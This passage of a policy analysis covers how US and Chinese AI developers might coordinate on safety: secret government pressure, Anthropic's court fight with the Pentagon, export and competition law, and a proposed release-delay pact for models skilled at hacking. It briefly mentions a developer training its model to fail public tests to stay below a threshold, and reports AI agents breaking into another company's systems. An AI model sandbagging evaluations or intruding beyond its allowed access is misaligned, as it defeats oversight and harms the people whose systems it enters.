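The US government also gives AI companies instructions without publishing them. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened this to "a secret regulatory regime". According to VandeHei, at least Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics that could help break encryption. The government asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. A joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December did not announce a pause. VandeHei also wrote that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models.

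This looks much like the informal approval that analysts expect Chinese developers to seek for their most capable models. In both countries, officials can reportedly influence a release without a published rule, and the public may not learn of it for months, if ever. Officials in either country could also prevent a company from keeping a promise to a foreign partner. If OpenAI had agreed to tell a Chinese developer about every severe danger it discovered, for example, the NSA would surely have objected to a report on breaking encryption.

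### What happened when Anthropic refused

An American AI developer can reject a military demand, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own account, the March designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

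Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one supply chain risk designation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Lin called it "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. According to Reuters, she also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

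On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems.

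Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider its ruling. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the government in three major cases since 2018.

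The courts have therefore given Anthropic only partial protection, and the dispute has hurt the company badly. But Anthropic kept its restrictions in place, openly criticised the government and won a court order against it. Four days after the company lost in court in Washington, Amodei was at the White House to sign the Accord. Although the government had punished Anthropic for its refusal, it still treated the company's signature as valuable.

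### Whether a Chinese developer could sue

Chinese companies have been able to sue government agencies under the Administrative Litigation Law since 1990, and plaintiffs sometimes win. An AI developer could use the law to challenge a fine or the refusal of a licence, for example.

The law is much less useful against the kinds of pressure that would threaten a safety agreement. Courts do not hear challenges to state acts in defence or foreign affairs, or to "administrative guidance", which is official advice that is not formally compulsory. A company that received a quiet warning at a meeting might therefore have nothing to challenge. Decisions from national security reviews of foreign investment and of data handling are final by law. The courts also work under the Party's leadership, so a judge would find it hard to rule against a policy that senior leaders supported.

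A Chinese developer can still lobby, delay, ask for an exception or interpret a vague instruction narrowly. These methods may work quite often, especially when ministries disagree. But a foreign partner would struggle to distinguish a company that was privately resisting pressure from one that had given in.

American courts reduce this problem but don't remove it. A lawsuit puts the government's demand and the company's answer on the public record if the company is willing to sue and the demand isn't classified. Anthropic was also defending restrictions on the use of its own product in its own country. If it had refused the Pentagon because of a promise to Zhipu, American judges would probably have been even more inclined to defer to the government.

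Independent courts can order the US government to stop punishing a company that resists an instruction, but no Chinese institution gives developers comparable protection against the central leadership. This difference applies to open disputes. When officials make a secret request, an American company can break its promises by quietly complying, just as a Chinese company can.

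## What could Chinese companies agree to with foreign developers?

Without seeking permission, a Chinese developer could probably promise foreign developers that it would delay the release of a dangerous open-weight model and announce the delay. It would probably need official approval to let foreigners examine the model before release or to send them unpublished details. American companies also face legal limits, so any agreement that goes much beyond public promises would need both governments' cooperation.

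### Contacts so far

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had held two private meetings with Chinese AI experts in Geneva in 2023. The article mentioned Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions on the Chinese side. If no Chinese developer took part, the three companies were talking to people who could advise the Chinese government but could not delay a model's release.

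The main industry body for frontier safety is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, which gives American developers a way to warn one another about a dangerous capability. No Chinese company is known to have joined the Forum.

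Chinese companies have joined broader groups. In 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, which works on ethics and good practice, but it left in 2020. Alibaba helped found MLCommons, which began by measuring the speed of AI systems and has since added a safety benchmark. Companies may find it easier to start with common tests than with common limits, because they can help design a test without promising to act on the result.

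The Seoul Commitments are the main text on frontier risks that developers from both countries have signed, but the signatories made their promises to the public, not to each other. If OpenAI weakened its pledge, Zhipu would have no special right to object, and Zhipu's own pledge would still stand. The preamble encourages companies to work towards sharing information but does not specify what they should share or with whom.

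### Obstacles on the American side

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. The department said their AI research was helping to modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputed. The listing means a supplier now needs a licence to send Zhipu anything that American export rules cover, including chips, software and unpublished technical information, and the department normally refuses to grant one.

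The listing does not make it illegal to talk to Zhipu, download its models or sign the same public pledge. The export rules also do not cover published information. OpenAI could therefore point Zhipu to a published hacking test, but would probably need a licence to send it an unpublished one. A limited exception for work on standards that will be published might cover a common method of scoring such tests. No developer is known to have used it for this.

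Other candidates have the same problem as Zhipu. Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime and Megvii, which all signed the AIIA Commitments, were already on the list. The department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, in March 2025.

Competition law is another obstacle. If rival companies agree on when to release their products, an American court may decide that they are illegally restricting supply. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. China's Anti-Monopoly Law specifically prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products, although it allows exemptions, including some for the public interest.

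Companies can ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable answer would not stop customers from suing, as American buyers did over Chinese vitamin C prices. The risk is much lower if each company sets and publishes its own policy.

Accusations of copying make agreements harder to reach. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' output. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. China called the accusation "groundless". If an American developer believes the accusation, it will hesitate to describe its safety methods to these firms, because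 explaining how a model learned to refuse certain requests may also help a rival train a better model.

American chip controls affect what a fair agreement would look like. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a November 2026 rule that closes a loophole through which Chinese developers rented American computing power in overseas data centres. The research firm estimates that strict enforcement of chip and computing controls would increase America's computing power advantage over Chinese firms in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. A Chinese company with less computing power would have more trouble catching up after a delay, so it might not accept that a three-month delay would set both sides back equally.

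### Amodei's proposal and Beijing's reply

In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The plan included China only in its final step, when the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei gave Zhipu and DeepSeek no separate role, though either could offer outside evaluators employee-level access on its own.

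The essay also recommended that Washington keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. A Chinese company could reasonably read this as an invitation to slow down and stay behind. Anthropic has also argued in a policy paper that America should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

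China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) points out that the ministry was treating an executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that President Trump also dismissed the essay, saying nothing in it would "stop our progress". Chinese officials will probably doubt that Anthropic can speak for itself, as some foreigners doubt that Zhipu can.

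Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher whom Stan quotes, gave a reason for the doubt. Liu argued that if AI decides national security, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". The same argument applies to DeepSeek.

Some of the distrust comes from engineers. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply. Liu also wrote that slowing his own work would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on. That argument would be much weaker if he could see competitors slowing down too.

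Officials rejected Amodei's plan but share some of his concerns. In the same week, China published Framework 3.0, which includes warnings about loss of control. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). An agreement limited to a danger both sides recognise, such as cyberattacks, would avoid the question of who should lead in AI.

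### The governments' dialogue

Two weeks after the essay, the governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence", and neither defines an AI incident.

Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that such a channel would need named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. It would then help each side learn quickly whether an attack was deliberate. Earlier hotlines have worked poorly. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

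The published terms give companies no part in either arrangement, and Lim and Kok identify private-sector involvement as a key missing element. OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly due to attend the state dinner during Xi's visit, but that is not a formal role. Yet the channel depends on companies, because a developer will often be the first to know that its agents have broken into someone else's system, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July. If the same thing happened at Moonshot, a warning to Anthropic through this channel would pass through two governments, and either could delay it or remove the technical details.

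Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Trump also mentioned "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Thorbecke writes.

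It is unclear whether the dialogue held its planned November session, and there is no public sign that developers took part in the Shenzhen talks. Before the September summit, Paul Triolo told Forlini that the governments had not agreed on their own role in AI safety, or on which models to test and how. Neither government has since announced an agreement on these points, so companies have no official common testing rule to follow.

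### Two Chinese views of restrictions

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, has said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, will require international cooperation. According to Thorbecke, Tang wanted safety "for not just one country, but for all the world". This is one of the clearest public signs that someone running a leading Chinese developer wants to work with foreigners on a severe risk. But Tang did not propose a limit or offer to delay any of Zhipu's work.

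Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, sounded much less willing at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao said "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hold back AI because of "one concern or another" (South China Morning Post, summarised in Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

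But Gao made an exception for systems that can exceed their original design or change their own goals. Self-improving AI could fall into this category, so Gao and Tang may disagree less than they appear to. Gong Ke, another senior adviser at the forum, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace of development, but also wanted strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation. Gao and Gong both seem more likely to accept a rule about a particular dangerous ability than a general limit on the pace of development.

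Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the discussion, warned that leading developers might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. Zhipu had a similar surprise with GLM-5.3. Because a company's forecast may be wrong, an agreement has to require tests during development and before release.

### An agreement on models that are good at hacking

Developers in both countries could agree to delay publishing the weights of any model above a stated level of hacking ability. The table gives possible terms, and its numbers are only examples.

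| Clause | Possible terms | Could a Chinese company do this alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model builds a finished exploit in 10 per cent of attempts on an agreed test | Yes |
| Testing | The developer tests the model before release, with its refusals removed | Yes, if the test uses published flaws |
| Notice | The developer announces within a week that a model has crossed the threshold | Probably, for a short public notice, but details could need approval |
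| Delay | The developer keeps the weights unpublished for 90 days | Yes, but officials could overrule it |
| Verification | Outsiders repeat the test | Yes after release, but it would probably need approval before |

No published Chinese rule prevents a company from adopting a threshold that it has worked out with foreign developers, but defining the threshold is harder. On one hacking test, Zhipu gave GLM-5.3 a score more than four times the one Anthropic gave it, partly because Zhipu counted unfinished exploits. The older GLM-5.2 would also have easily crossed a 10 per cent threshold under Zhipu's method. The companies would need to agree on the scoring, the number of attempts and the tools available to the model for a percentage threshold to mean the same thing to each of them.

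They would also need to make the threshold fair. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so a promise to delay publication would not constrain it, while Zhipu's business depends partly on open models. To balance this, American developers could promise to delay general access to a closed model that crosses the same threshold. According to Faisal, Amodei has proposed a statutory wait of 60 to 90 days for new AI capabilities, so they might consider a delay of that length.

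A Chinese developer can test its own model without permission. Using only published flaws in the test avoids the Chinese rule against sending details of undisclosed ones abroad. But if the whole test is public, a developer that wants to stay below the threshold can train its model to fail those tasks. If the test is secret, an American developer may need a licence to share it with Zhipu. One solution is for a tester in each country to write its own secret questions, following a published design.

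The safest notice would be a short public statement that a model has crossed the threshold and that its developer is delaying the release of its weights. It would leave out the technical details that Chinese secrecy rules and American export controls make hard to share. A public statement also suits Zhipu because its shares trade in Hong Kong, where a company generally has to tell all its investors about news that could move its share price. Privately telling rivals that a flagship model is delayed could cause trouble with the stock exchange and with competition regulators.

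Foreign developers would want to know more, such as which training method produced the new ability. A Chinese company would be wise to get official approval before answering. Officials could also forbid the short notice itself. The company might then still delay the release but break its promise to announce the delay, and its partners could not distinguish it from an ordinary late release.

Zhipu's two-week delay of the GLM-5.3 weights shows that a company can delay a release without any known order from officials. Officials could overrule such a decision, but they might well push for a longer delay, since in 2026 they were discussing limits on foreign access to advanced models. An order to withhold a model for six months would not break a company's promise to withhold it for three, but an order to release it early, perhaps to compete with a new American model, would.

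A more likely problem is that the company would give the weights privately to a state agency during the 90 days. The clause covers only publication, so this would not break it. American companies would want the same exception, since Anthropic already offers its strongest hacking model to selected organisations. Each side would have to accept that the other's government might use the model before the public could.

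Verification is much easier once a model's weights are public, because a foreign laboratory can repeat the test. If the model clearly crosses the threshold and the developer never gave notice, the developer's partners will have good reason to suspect a breach, perhaps within days. But they could not undo the release. They should also allow a margin for error, because outsiders with better tools may get more out of a model than its developer could in a good-faith test.

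Checking a model before release would require much more cooperation. The developer would have to give foreign testers the weights or access to its servers, and under the new export rules it might have to register the transfer or get a licence. A Chinese laboratory could do the test instead, but foreigners would then have to trust it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) likewise covers both methods that one country can use alone and methods that need both countries.

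Chinese signatories would have the opposite difficulty with closed American models, since they could not download one to check it. They would have to rely on outside evaluators working inside the American companies. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. The US government seems very unlikely to let a Chinese evaluator join them.

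### Three ways to organise it

The companies could make parallel promises, each separately publishing the same threshold and delay. This is the only design they could start using immediately. It needs no licence for Zhipu, carries less risk under competition law and would continue even if talks between the governments broke down. Thorbecke expects appeals to self-interest to achieve more than a top-down accord, and thinks companies could begin sharing safety information without a treaty. Some companies are already accepting delays. Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to fix security problems, according to Faisal.

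The main weakness of parallel promises is that any company can drop its promise when keeping it becomes expensive. American developers have weakened earlier pledges, and the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul Commitments have not published the frameworks they promised. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. One company's refusal could also undo the arrangement. If DeepSeek released a similar model during Zhipu's 90 days, Zhipu would lose customers and the public would gain little protection.

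In a company agreement endorsed by both states, the developers would write the terms and the governments would remove the legal obstacles. The US Commerce Department could license the exchange of certain test materials with Zhipu, and the Justice Department could say that it would not object to the delay. China could confirm that sending specified test results abroad does not break its secrecy or data laws. The long dispute over Chinese audit papers ended only when the two governments reached an agreement of this kind. A company agreement would use the developers' technical knowledge and could start with a handful of them.

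It would also let either government stop the agreement by withdrawing its endorsement during a quarrel over tariffs or chips. The companies would then be back to parallel promises, or worse off if a regulator told them to end all contact. It is also unclear whose endorsement would be enough in China, where MIIT's institute organises companies' pledges, the CAC controls the launch of chatbots and the commerce ministry controls exports. One of them might still stop a company that another had approved.

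A state agreement that companies carry out would best address the risk that Beijing overrules a developer, because Beijing itself would have made the promise. It could cover every Chinese developer, including newcomers and companies that would never volunteer. China could enforce it by making the cyber test part of filing and using its export rules to control the release of weights. A common rule would also answer Bessent's objection to slowing down. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes him as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

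But this would be the slowest design to negotiate, and neither government seems close to agreeing to it. Trump opposes global rules, and Congress might have to pass a law before the United States could force private companies to delay their models. The two states would also have the strongest reasons to cheat, since their armies and intelligence services want models that are good at hacking. A company that noticed its own government breaking the agreement would find it hard to report, particularly in China, where the report could count as leaking state secrets.
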